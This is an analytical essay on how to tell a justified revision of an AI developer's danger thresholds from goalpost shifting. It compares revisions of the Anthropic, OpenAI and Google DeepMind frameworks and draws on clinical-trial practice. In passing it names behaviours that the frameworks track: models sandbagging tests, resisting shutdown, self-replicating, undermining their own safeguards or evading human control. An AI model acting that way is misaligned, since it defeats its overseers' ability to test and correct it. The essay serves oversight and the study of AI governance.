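# How to tell a justified change to an AI danger threshold from moving the goalposts

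## Danger thresholds and why they get revised

A danger threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards, restrict release or stop. Company documents mostly call it a "capability threshold". Companies that build the most capable AI models began publishing these thresholds in 2023 in documents called safety frameworks, which also contain the required safeguards and the rules for deciding what to do when a model reaches a threshold. The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, describes thresholds as set in advance to indicate when a model's potential risks call for a closer look and sometimes for stronger safeguards.

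Setting danger thresholds in advance matters because a company that waits until just before a launch to decide how much danger is acceptable has a strong incentive to approve the launch. Yet developers keep revising their thresholds, sometimes just as their models approach them. Readers of the new version then have to work out whether the company changed a threshold because it was wrong or because it was inconvenient.

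### The chain from harm to consequence

Frameworks differ in layout, but most rest on the same chain of five links. An invented developer, Alder, will illustrate it.

The harm Alder wants to prevent is a small criminal gang blacking out a large city for days. It cannot wait for a blackout to learn whether its models make one more likely, so it sets its danger threshold at an ability that would worry it, which is guiding a person with no hacking experience through an attack on a power company's control systems. Alder cannot observe that ability directly without having novices attack a real power company. It therefore picks a stand-in test, an evaluation whose result it will take as evidence of whether a model has reached the threshold. It builds 40 practice networks that resemble a power company's and decides to treat a model that breaks into 20 of them unaided as having reached the threshold.

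The next link is the required safeguard, the protection that Alder must have in place for such a model. Alder chooses a filter that blocks requests for help with attacks and tighter security around the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the trained model), because a thief with the weights could run the model without the filter. The last link is the consequence, which is that Alder does not release the model if either protection is missing.

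Each link only approximates the one before it. The practice networks are tidier than real ones, so a model that fails the test could still help a patient attacker, and one that passes could be useless against a power company with alert staff. Alder can also revise one link without changing the others. If it raises the pass mark from 20 networks to 30, a model that breaks into 25 no longer needs the filter, even though the wording of the danger threshold hasn't changed.

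Most of this chain appears in the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a catalogue of possible good practice published days before that year's AI Safety Summit. It suggested that developers define thresholds by the outcomes they want to avoid, tie them to specific observations, commit to safeguards at each one, and prepare to pause if a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are in place. It also said the observations should be clear enough that several people with the same information would agree on whether a model has met the threshold.

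### Three frameworks and a promise made in Seoul

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The policy sorts safeguards into graded sets called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, which the company has applied to its more capable models since May 2025, mainly defends against people with modest resources and expertise who want chemical or biological weapons. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for such weapons, for sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings, and for the automation of research. It separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic introduced this separation when it removed its earlier promise to pause regardless of what rivals do.

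OpenAI's framework dates from December 2023. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers three areas of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a threshold called High and another called Critical. OpenAI may not deploy a model at High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risk. At Critical, it also needs safeguards during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified them. OpenAI first placed a model at Critical in September 2026, in *Path to Astra*.

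Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with a framework whose thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels. The April 2026 version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. Google calls its stand-in tests "early warning evaluations". It also sets an "alert threshold" a little below each critical level, so that it can tell when a model is getting close.

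The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) identifies one core question that companies ask about biology, with slight variations. They ask whether a model can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or use a biological threat, compared with the other resources they have. OpenAI measures this help against the tools available in 2021, while Google measures it against a world without generative AI. A company could therefore change its threshold by changing only the point of comparison.

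Many of these documents are meant to fulfil a promise. On 21 May 2024, around the time of a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, signed up to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, to check whether a model had breached them and how close it was, and to explain how they had chosen them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep its risk below the threshold. The UK government announced at the time that companies without a framework would publish one before a summit in France in early 2025.

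In the voluntary Seoul commitments, the signatories wrote that their approaches "may evolve" and promised to tell the public about any changes and give their reasons. They expected trusted outsiders, including home governments, to have some input when companies define thresholds. They accepted no other conditions on revisions, such as outside approval or a ban on weakening a threshold.

### Why honest revision is unavoidable

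When Anthropic wrote its first policy, language models were essentially chat windows. They now browse the web, write and run code, and carry out long strings of actions by themselves, as Anthropic (2026) noted when announcing the third version. In 2023 the company described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank, hoping to fill them in once it better understood more capable models. One early threshold, for a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help, was a placeholder. Anthropic explains in its changelog that it wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats.

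OpenAI's rule for Critical models has a similar gap, though this one is deliberate. The rule halts development until OpenAI specifies adequate safeguards, so those safeguards still have to be written. The parts already written also go out of date. In August 2026, OpenAI said that its framework no longer fitted the systems it was building, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Less than three months earlier, OpenAI (2026) had called the same framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

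Tests for a threshold tend to stop being useful before its definition needs revising. A test saturates when nearly every new model passes it, and evaluators then learn almost nothing from a pass. If Alder's next model breaks into all 40 practice networks, Alder learns that the networks are too easy, but not whether a novice with the model could black out a city. Anthropic reports roughly this problem in biology. Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that a given model's risk is low, but the passes are not strong evidence that the risk is high. The company supported a large trial in a working laboratory to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

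This is Anthropic's account of its own difficulty, and as a developer it stands to gain from the view that nobody can be sure its models are dangerous. But Anthropic also says it put the safeguards in place in the doubtful cases, which is more expensive than leaving them out.

Thresholds also get revised because their wording is ambiguous. Anthropic found preset levels "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, because it could tell that a model was close to a threshold but not whether the model had crossed it. One of its thresholds depends partly on AI doubling the pace of AI progress. If AI tools sped research up enormously but something else, such as a chip shortage, slowed it down by as much, sensible readers could disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic has since decided that it would not have, but concedes that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".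 Google also acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "subjective analysis", and it labels its threshold for manipulation exploratory.

When the UK government drew up its catalogue in 2023, it expected a gap between what a threshold is for and the tests then in use, because the science of evaluation was young. It advised developers to keep refining their methods to narrow the gap. OpenAI calls its framework a "living document" in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, and Anthropic uses the same phrase for its policy. It would be worrying if a framework had not been revised since 2023.

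### Why revision is suspect

An AI developer writes the danger threshold for its own models, whereas a carmaker does not set the emissions limit for its own engines. The developer also chooses the stand-in test, usually runs it, sees the score before outsiders do, and bears the consequences if the score is too high.

The companies describe this arrangement openly in their frameworks. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, ordinarily make the final decision on whether the company's own risk assessment is adequate. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and senior leadership can accept or reject the recommendation while a board committee monitors the decision. Google assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function", which it does not name.

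OpenAI's new monitoring for its most capable training runs adds about 20% to the computing they need, Constantin reports, and the company had also paused training for about two weeks. A halt at the Critical threshold would set the company back much further, since rivals not bound by such a rule could continue.

Anthropic writes that it could have defined its higher safety levels to make compliance easy, but that doing so would have undermined the spirit of its policy. It also publishes a list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and says it will "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious simply because the company cannot achieve them. This is a weak promise, but it fairly describes the behaviour an outside judge should look for.

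Google's rules allow it to move an alert threshold after a model has reached it. Google first assesses how close the model is to the critical level above, and may update the alert threshold if it finds the model still distant and the risk acceptable. This is defensible because a threshold deliberately set early will sometimes trigger an unnecessary warning, but a company that simply wanted to avoid the warning would make the same change.

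### Recalibration, goalpost shifting and four tests

Alder might raise its pass mark from 20 networks to 30 in two different situations, and the revised framework would read the same in both. In the first, Alder's engineers notice in March, with no new model in training, that ten of the practice networks share a flaw that any beginner's tutorial explains. Breaking into those ten takes no skill, so the engineers add ten to the mark. In the second, a new model breaks into 24 networks in June. The launch is due in July, the filter is not ready, and Alder concludes at a meeting that 20 was always too strict.

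The March revision is a recalibration because it makes a threshold or safeguard track the original harm better, and Alder would have made it whatever its latest model scored. The June revision is goalpost shifting, which is when a developer makes a revision to avoid the consequences of a threshold that a model has reached or will soon reach.

Real cases can have features of both. Suppose the ten networks really are flawed, but nobody at Alder looks for flaws until June, when a score of 24 threatens the launch. The new mark is a better measure of the danger, but Alder would never have adopted it if the model had scored 12. By the definitions above, this is goalpost shifting, even though everything in Alder's explanation is true.

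The definitions turn on motive, and nobody outside the company can observe that. Whether Alder would have made the same change after a different score is a question about something that never happened. Alder's own staff may not know the answer, since people under pressure to launch tend to find the arguments for launching persuasive. An outsider can see, at best, the old text and the new one, the dates, who signed off, and the explanation. From these come four tests to put to any revision:

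- Direction: does the revision loosen the framework, by allowing a model or practice that the old version restricted, or tighten it, by restricting one that the old version allowed?
- Timing: did the developer settle on the revision before it knew, or could guess, how its model would score?
- Approval: did the revision need the consent of anyone who was free to refuse and had nothing riding on the launch?
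- Reasons: do the published reasons hold up for a reader who checks them against the evidence and knows nothing of the model's score?

A judge who looked only at the direction of the change would condemn Alder's March revision as well as its June one, because a model that breaks into 25 networks would not reach the threshold under either. The judge can distinguish the two by their timing if Alder has published the dates. If it hasn't, the judge would want to see the ten flawed networks.

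## Finding what changed and which way it moved

Alder changed one number, so anyone who compared its two frameworks could see the change. Real revisions are harder to follow. When Anthropic replaced the first version of its policy in October 2024, it listed 11 notable changes, some stricter and some laxer, but left out one that a journalist asked about seven months later.

### Comparing the two versions

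The first step is to get both versions in full, which is usually easy. Anthropic keeps its old policies online, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists all four versions of the company's framework with their dates.

The next step is to mark every sentence in the old version in which the company commits itself to something, and look for its counterpart in the new one. Someone who reads only the new version and the developer's change log can miss a deleted promise, because it leaves no trace in the new version and the developer decides what goes in the log. Software that highlights differences helps with small edits, but it is little use when a company has reorganised the whole document, because it then highlights nearly everything.

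The next step is to sort the edits by what they change. Some change a link in the chain from Alder's example: the danger threshold, the stand-in test, the required safeguard or the consequence. Others change the process, such as how often the company tests its models, who signs off and what it publishes. Companies tend to announce new thresholds prominently, but a change elsewhere can matter just as much, as with Alder's pass mark.

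The last step is to test which way each edit moved the framework, by looking for a model or practice that the two versions treat differently. If an honest search turns up no such case, the edit is a clarification. An edit that loosens the framework in some cases and tightens it in others needs a separate record for each direction, because a stricter rule on bioweapons doesn't make up for a laxer one on cyberattacks.

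A change in Google's rules on retesting shows why judging which way a rule moved requires the full text. In September 2025, Google said it would reassess a later version of a model if it had meaningful new capabilities. In April 2026, Google added a second condition, that the new capabilities could undermine its reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. This edit is probably a clarification, though it looks like a loosening when read alone. A parenthesis in the 2025 version already excused Google from repeating any step "where a previous risk assessment is still appropriate", so it is hard to think of a model that the old rule would have covered and the new one would not.

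### Anthropic's October 2024 revision

Version 2.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy is a good example to practise on because its edits touch most parts of the framework, and some tighten it while others loosen it. The table lists seven of these edits, drawn from Anthropic's text and change log.

| What Anthropic changed | What it touches | A case that the two versions treat differently | Direction |
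|---|---|---|---|
| Turned the threshold for autonomous replication into a "checkpoint" | Threshold and consequence | A model that can do many software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, but not a junior researcher's job. It used to need ASL-3 safeguards and now needs more testing | Loosens |
| Replaced preset tests with a written case that the model is far from the threshold | Stand-in test | A model that triggers no preset test, but that Anthropic cannot show to be safe (newly restricted). A model that triggers one, but that Anthropic argues is still far away (newly allowed) | Both |
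| Lengthened the testing interval from three months to six | Process | A model with four months of fine-tuning since its last full assessment | Loosens |
| Dropped the sixfold safety buffer | Stand-in test | A model that is five times short of a threshold | Loosens |
| Added a threshold for AI research | Threshold | A model that can do a junior researcher's job | Tightens, but less than it seems |
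| Removed defences against distillation (training a copycat model on another model's answers) from ASL-2 | Required safeguard | Keeping an ASL-2 model without those defences | Loosens |
| Introduced written reports on capabilities and safeguards | Process | Deploying a model without such a report | Tightens |

Counting rows would be misleading because some of these edits matter far more than others and a few are easy to misread.

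Replacing preset tests with a written case makes the policy stricter in one respect, because Anthropic must act as though a model has reached a threshold if it cannot show that the model is unlikely to reach it. Claude Opus 4 received ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 on similar reasoning, because the company could not clearly rule out that the model needed them. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the case is good enough, and they could also accept an argument that a worrying score means little. The preset tests had been a weaker constraint than the change log implies. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* pointed out that the old policy neither specified any evaluation in full detail nor suggested that Anthropic would design the evaluations before training a model.

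Anthropic measures progress in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. A fourfold rise means that a model has improved as much as it would have with four times the computing power in training. Both versions require a new round of testing after a fourfold rise. The old one also required a safety buffer, meaning that the tests had to give warning while a model was still a factor of six short of the threshold. A model that narrowly avoided the warning could therefore grow fourfold before its next test and still be a factor of one and a half short of the threshold.

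Anthropic has replaced the fixed buffer with informal forecasts of how much a model's results will improve before the next round. This edit counts as a loosening because the company is now allowed to clear a model that would have failed under the old number, even though a cautious forecaster might leave a wider margin than six. The same goes for any edit that replaces a number with a judgement. The direction test is based on what a company has allowed itself to do, because a reader cannot know in advance how strictly it will use its discretion.

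The new threshold for AI research looks like the strictest item on the list. A model reaches it if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress. Anthropic defined the speed-up as two years of average progress in one year. It put average progress for 2018 to 2024 at about 35-fold a year, by multiplying a 4.2-fold growth in computing power, a 2.8-fold gain from better algorithms and a threefold gain from improvements after training. Two years at that rate multiply to 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold.

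To rule out the research threshold, Anthropic considers it enough to show that a model has not reached the checkpoint. By that reasoning, any model that reaches the research threshold has already passed the checkpoint. The checkpoint replaced a threshold that had triggered stronger safeguards by itself. If the checkpoint and that old threshold are at about the same level, as the change log suggests, the old policy would have restricted every model that the new threshold restricts, and would have done so earlier. Together, the two edits raise the level of autonomy at which ASL-3 security is required.

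The new threshold does add something, since Anthropic said in October 2024 that it expected to require stronger security there, along with a strong argument that the model is not pursuing goals of its own. It put off setting the exact requirements until a model reached the checkpoint.

Headings in a change log can mislead too. Anthropic disclosed the removal of the distillation defences under a heading that begins "Clarified". Its stated reason is that models at ASL-2 are not yet dangerous enough for copying to matter much. That may well be right, but the change reduced what Anthropic has to do, so it was more than a clarification.

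### The promise to define ASL-4

The omission from the October 2024 change log concerned one of Anthropic's earliest promises. In 2023 the company wrote that it would "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". The promise was meant to keep the company's definitions one level ahead of its models, so that it could recognize the next level of danger before a model reached it.

That sentence does not appear in version 2.0. Anthropic wrote instead that it was working on the thresholds that would require ASL-4 and would add them in an update, but it gave no date. It also said that before deploying any model that needed ASL-3 safeguards, it would assess the model against "the forthcoming Capability Thresholds" for ASL-4. This keeps part of the promise by implication, since Anthropic would need to write the thresholds before assessing a model against them. The change log does not mention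 the old sentence, although Anthropic committed in the same document to recording "any differences from the prior draft" there.

Anthropic removed the wording in October 2024 and disclosed the change five and a half months later, in the change log of version 2.1, dated 31 March 2025. In the last item, headed "Iterative Commitment", it wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment to define evaluations one level ahead, because thresholds do not fall naturally into levels. It promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. A generous reader could date the decision to March, because an implied version of the commitment had survived until then.

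In version 2.1, Anthropic also did part of what it had promised. It added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme, for which it expected to require ASL-4 safeguards. It also split the AI research threshold in two and required at least ASL-4 security at the higher one. It left most of the detail about ASL-4 to a future update, but committed to describing the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it, which was one level later than the 2023 deadline.

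The 2023 policy barred the company from deploying a model that needs ASL-3 safeguards before it had written the evaluations for ASL-4. Version 2.1 allows this, so the edit loosened the rule.

The hypothetical case became real within two months. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company's latest policy did not publicly define ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which changed what the levels meant. The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time, citing its defined process for updates.

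After Obsolete published its article, Anthropic added that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete accepted this but replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", which were still missing. Obsolete also corrected its account of how Anthropic had disclosed dropping the promise. Anthropic's main version-history page did not explicitly mention the change, but a marked-up copy linked from that page did. A reader commented that the change log at the end of version 2.1 also disclosed it.

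Obsolete was right that the company had weakened the promise. The word "quietly" is fair for the first five and a half months but harsh after that, because the March entry is explicit and gives a reason. The change was still easy to miss. In the exchange Obsolete reported, a journalist asked about the promise and Anthropic's spokesperson pointed them to the October 2024 revision, whose change log does not mention it.

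Anthropic could also have argued that it had not yet "reached" ASL-3 when it released Claude Opus 4, because it applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution and had not determined that the model needed them. That argument matters to whether the company broke its promise, but it doesn't affect the direction of the edit, because version 2.1 would have allowed the release even if the model had certainly needed ASL-3.

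Later change logs are no more dependable. Anthropic's log covers the complete rewrite of February 2026 in two sentences, one of which refers readers to a separate announcement. The April 2026 entry describes the changes as "mostly clarificatory" and then mentions "some substantive changes" to the threshold for automated research, without indicating which way the threshold moved.

### What OpenAI stopped tracking

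OpenAI's April 2025 revision mainly changed which dangers its framework covers. OpenAI now tracks a danger, with thresholds and required safeguards, only if it meets five criteria. The danger must be plausible, measurable and severe enough to cause thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI studies some dangers that don't meet all five criteria as "research categories", without setting thresholds for them.

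In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It now handles persuasion through its public rules for how models should behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. If a model is extraordinarily good at changing people's minds but unremarkable at biology, hacking and AI research, its persuasive ability would have counted under the old framework, but no persuasion score can hold up its release under the new one.

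OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons down to a research category. It still builds in safeguards against requests for help with these weapons, but a model no longer reaches a threshold by being able to help someone obtain a nuclear weapon. The listed response is to "heighten safeguards" in consultation with the US government.

OpenAI split its old category of model autonomy into three. It kept fully tracking self-improvement and set separate thresholds for it. The ability to act for long periods without direction became a research category, as did the ability to survive, replicate and resist shutdown. If a model had this last ability, OpenAI's listed response would be to start tracking the ability, so the company would have to write the threshold after such a model already existed.

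OpenAI also tightened parts of its framework. It added research categories for "sandbagging", when a model deliberately underperforms in tests, and for models that undermine their own safeguards. If a model that has reached High or Critical in a tracked area also shows signs of undermining safeguards, OpenAI's argument for releasing it should hold up despite those signs. OpenAI lists this as a "potential response", which is weaker than a requirement, but it is aimed at a real gap. The company also introduced written reports on safeguards. However, it loosened the framework by adding a clause that lets it lower its safeguards in some circumstances if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones.

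OpenAI also removed the "low" and "medium" levels, explaining that they had played no operational part in its work. If so, the change releases no model from any requirement and counts as a clarification. But it also removes a public sign that a model is approaching High, which is a real loss to readers who relied on it.

OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), makes the change look better than the framework itself does. In it, OpenAI presents the new research categories as an addition and lists nuclear and radiological dangers among them, without mentioning that it used to track these dangers fully. Someone who read only the announcement would record a new category, but in the framework's change log OpenAI writes that it is moving these dangers into the research categories.

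The five criteria give OpenAI a principled way to concentrate on the worst dangers, and outsiders can argue with them more easily than with a bare list. But the "measurable" criterion is a problem, because a danger that nobody knows how to test for fails it however large the danger is. OpenAI considers nuclear risks likely to be much more severe than radiological ones, but also says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. A danger can therefore lose its threshold partly because it is hard to study.

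### Google DeepMind's four versions

Google DeepMind has revised its May 2024 framework three times, in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. The first version is worth comparing with the latest, because comparing only neighbouring versions would hide slow drift.

Google's first version had seven critical levels in four areas: autonomy, biology, cybersecurity and AI research. The latest has five critical levels, plus two "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. The drop from seven to five is weak evidence by itself of which way the thresholds moved, because Google merged some levels and widened others.

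Google DeepMind added several dangers to its framework. The biological levels became one level that also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. In 2024, the framework left misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against the people in charge of it, for future work. By February 2025 it addressed misalignment in the form of deceptive alignment, according to the summary in *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents. The September 2025 version includes a level for harmful manipulation, whereas OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework that year.

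In 2024, Google had a critical level for a model that could acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware, and another for fully automated attacks on organisations with weak security. By September 2025, both levels were gone. The remaining cyberattack level requires help with high-impact attacks and additional expected harm "at severe scale". A model that could break into thousands of small businesses, but do little damage at each, might have reached the old level but might not reach the new one.

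Small changes of wording matter most in the levels for AI research. In 2024, a model reached the lower level if it "could" significantly accelerate research when widely deployed, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. Now it reaches that level if it "has been used" to accelerate AI development and progress has sped up substantially as a result. A model that could triple the pace but has not yet been deployed meets only the 2024 definition. A model now reaches the level only after the acceleration has happened, though the threshold should give warning beforehand.

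Google tightened the higher level in one way and loosened it in another. In 2024 a model had to be able to automate AI research at "a fraction of human labor costs". Now roughly equal costs are enough, so an automated researcher that costs about as much as a human would count today but would not have counted then. But in 2024 Google had also committed to act if a model reached the warning stage before safeguards were ready, either by putting deployment or development on hold or by adding measures to keep the model from reaching a critical level unprotected. It has since dropped that commitment.

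OpenAI called its new categories "sharper" in April 2025, and Google DeepMind (2025) said it had "sharpened" its definitions when it announced its September version. Such wording is a reason to compare the new text with the old, because a narrower definition leaves out cases that the old one covered.

In the April 2026 revision, Google raised the recommended security for its misuse levels, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. It also gave one danger a lower label but stronger rules. The September 2025 version had a critical level for models with enough stealth and awareness of their surroundings to undermine human control, but Google called the whole section "illustrative only" and set no conditions for accepting the risk. In April 2026, it demoted this to a tracked level with almost the same wording and attached conditions to it. The new version therefore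 restricts models that the old one did not, even though the lower label makes the change look like a loosening.

The same revision removed a higher level, for models that could undermine human control even while people monitored their outputs. That level was also illustrative, so removing it loosened no requirement. But the framework now has no separate level for this more alarming case, and the change log does not list the deletion.

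The log also omits two loosenings, unless a reader counts them under its entry for "more detail on our risk management process". First, Google can now move an alert threshold that a model has already reached. In September 2025, Google described additional testing as the response for a model still far from the critical level. Second, a footnote allows Google to give a new model to a small number of trusted testers without the full capability assessment if an internal body finds the remaining risk acceptable.

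Even careful outside readers can overlook edits like these. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a member of the research organisation GovAI called the revision a meaningful improvement and praised the tracked levels and the higher security standard. The reviewer also criticised the framework for not explaining how "significant" harm differs from "severe" harm. But the review's list of changes omits both the footnote and the new freedom to move alert thresholds. The overall verdict may still be right, since both changes are modest compared with the security upgrade, but a reader should know about them before agreeing.

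### Where direction misleads

By September 2025 all three companies had stopped treating self-replication as a full danger threshold. Anthropic had made it a checkpoint, OpenAI had made it a research category, and Google no longer had a level for it. Each change counts as a loosening under the direction test, but that doesn't show whether the change was a mistake.

There is a decent argument that the companies were not moving the goalposts. Anthropic had adopted its threshold as a placeholder and came to believe that the abilities described in it did not call for ASL-3. OpenAI said that its account of how replication would lead to severe harm was not yet mature enough for full tracking. A model that can rent a server and copy itself, but can't do anything dangerous there, may not justify the most expensive safeguards. If three companies learned this separately, their revisions should be similar.

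They would also look alike if the threshold had become inconvenient for all three. The companies were building agents that work for long periods without supervision, and these are the most likely to reach a threshold for autonomy. A reader needs to check the dates, the test results and the quality of the published reasons to tell these explanations apart.

Loosening a policy can improve safety. Anthropic says that testing every three months forced its teams to favour frequent evaluations over thorough ones. If so, they may understand a model better by testing it thoroughly twice a year than by testing it hastily four times. The edit still loosens the policy, but it may have been the right decision.

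Tightening deserves the same suspicion, because a company can add a threshold that its models won't approach for years and give up nothing today. A new threshold is also more newsworthy than a longer testing interval, so it can draw attention away from whatever the company weakened in the same revision. In October 2024, whether or not anyone intended it, Anthropic's research threshold made its policy look stricter on autonomy just as the trigger for ASL-3 moved further away.

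A change to a threshold matters more when the developer's current models are close to the case it covers, so it makes little sense to subtract the loosenings from the tightenings. For example, a laxer rule for a model two months from release matters more than a stricter rule for one that nobody yet knows how to build.

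## Whether the change came before the results

When a developer loosens a rule two months before a release, it may already know that the model would break the old one. The timing test checks whether the change came before the results. If Alder raises its pass mark to 30 in March, before it has a new model to test, it cannot have chosen that number because the model scored 24.

A change made after the results needs explaining, but it doesn't prove that the developer fitted the threshold to them. Alder's engineers might have come across the ten flawed networks in June by chance, and they might have reported them whatever the score was. A change made before the results does rule out that kind of fitting. The timing matters mainly when a developer loosens a rule. A developer that tightens a rule after an alarming score has reacted to the result, but it hasn't escaped any consequences.

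### How clinical trials handle the same problem

A clinical trial's primary endpoint is the outcome researchers use to judge whether a treatment works, such as the number of deaths within five years. Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers measure 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck. The chance that at least one looks like a success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so researchers who chose their endpoint after seeing the data could report a benefit in most such trials. To prevent this, many countries require researchers to enter their outcomes in a public, time-stamped registry at the start of the trial.

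Researchers may still change an endpoint partway through a trial. Evans (2007), in *When and How Can Endpoints Be Changed*, argues that the main consideration is whether the decision is independent of the trial's own data. Evans wants reviewers to ask where the new information came from, whether anyone had looked at interim data, and who made the decision. News from another trial can justify a change if the people deciding know nothing about how their own trial is going. This standard is hard to meet because people can learn a lot without a formal analysis. A doctor who notices that certain patients are improving may get a "sense" of the result. Even the combined figures for both groups can reveal it, since a very high overall response rate means that both groups did well.

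The Post-CABG trial, which Evans describes, easily met the standard. It compared two ways of lowering blood fats after heart bypass surgery, and it began without a primary endpoint. The decisive scans were due five years after each patient joined, so the team could choose its endpoint while there were no results to look at. The rule can be strict. In the Physicians' Health Study, aspirin seemed unlikely to reduce total deaths, the primary endpoint, but there was evidence that it prevented heart attacks. The US Food and Drug Administration still did not approve it for that purpose, because the researchers had not made heart attacks their primary endpoint in advance.

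Some late changes are harder to judge. In January 2018, 11 months before it was due to finish, the seven-year ISCHEMIA heart trial changed the primary endpoint in its registry entry from two kinds of event to five. According to *Downstream Change of the Primary Endpoint in the ISCHEMIA Trial*, the 2012 protocol had allowed an independent panel to change the endpoint if the two groups together had fewer events than expected. But the full protocol only appeared on the public registry in February, a month after the change. A rule for revisions is much more reassuring if outsiders can read it before anyone uses it.

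Researchers also break these rules often. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. All five journals had endorsed CONSORT, guidelines that ask authors to report every outcome they specified in advance and to declare and explain any changes. (The current edition, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, still asks for this.) The team compared the outcomes in each published article with those in a protocol dated before the trial began or, if they couldn't find one, in a registry entry from before the start. Two researchers and a senior academic checked each comparison. The team counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the authors had declared the change.

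Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had discrepancies that called for a correction. The trial researchers correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new, an average of more than five per trial. The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received.

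These counts don't show that the authors switched outcomes to flatter their results. Goldacre and colleagues did not judge motives, and they compared the plan at the start with the article at the end, which doesn't show when the outcomes changed. An earlier review they cite gives more cause for suspicion. Eight studies in it looked at how switching affected statistical significance, and they found that it favoured significant results in half the trials.

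COMPare was possible because researchers had published dated records of their plans. *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* used registry histories to check whether and at what stage primary outcomes changed in 1,746 trials at German university medical centres. In 66 trials, researchers made a major change to a primary outcome between start and completion, and in 49 they made one between completion and publication. No public registry records when AI developers plan and run their evaluations, so anyone judging a revised threshold has to reconstruct the dates.

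### Why a model's results have no single date

In a blinded trial, the researchers don't know which patients received which treatment until the end, so "before the results" has a clear meaning. But AI developers learn their results in instalments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes how the company tested multiple snapshots of Claude Opus 4, which are copies of the model from different points in its training. Some had safety training and others did not, and Anthropic generally ran every evaluation on each one.

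A developer can also see a result coming. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic planned to forecast test results and to track effective compute during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge mass of text. Developers can also learn what to expect from the previous model's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, did somewhat better than earlier models on tasks related to biological weapons. After that launch, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic decided to put stronger protections on its next top model even if it had not yet found that the model needed them. That was prudent, but it also means that Anthropic expected to use the ASL-3 standard long before it had final scores for Claude Opus 4.

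If the developer is revising a required safeguard, the result that matters may be about the company's defences rather than the model. A company that is building new defences knows which requirements it is struggling to meet, and someone who looked only at the dates of the model's tests would miss this. Anthropic, for example, had already brought in outside auditors to examine its initial design for ASL-3 security, and they had suggested important improvements.

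The comparison with medicine is imperfect in a way that favours AI developers, who often discover that a test is too easy only when a model passes it. Human experts average 22.1% on one virology test, and Anthropic used that score as its threshold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already beaten it, so Anthropic now considers the test saturated. Nobody could have learned this without running the test on a capable model, so banning revisions prompted by results would rule out some of the best-founded ones.

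Most developers therefore cannot meet Evans's standard of ignorance. At Anthropic, for example, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes to the policy and also received the reports on what each model could do. It is more realistic to ask how much the developer knew when it decided on the change. A developer knows least before it starts training the next model and most once it has the final scores, and it has partial knowledge for months in between.

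### Building the timeline

The easiest date to find is the revision's effective date, which Anthropic lists for every version of its policy. The company must have decided on the change by then, and probably did so earlier.

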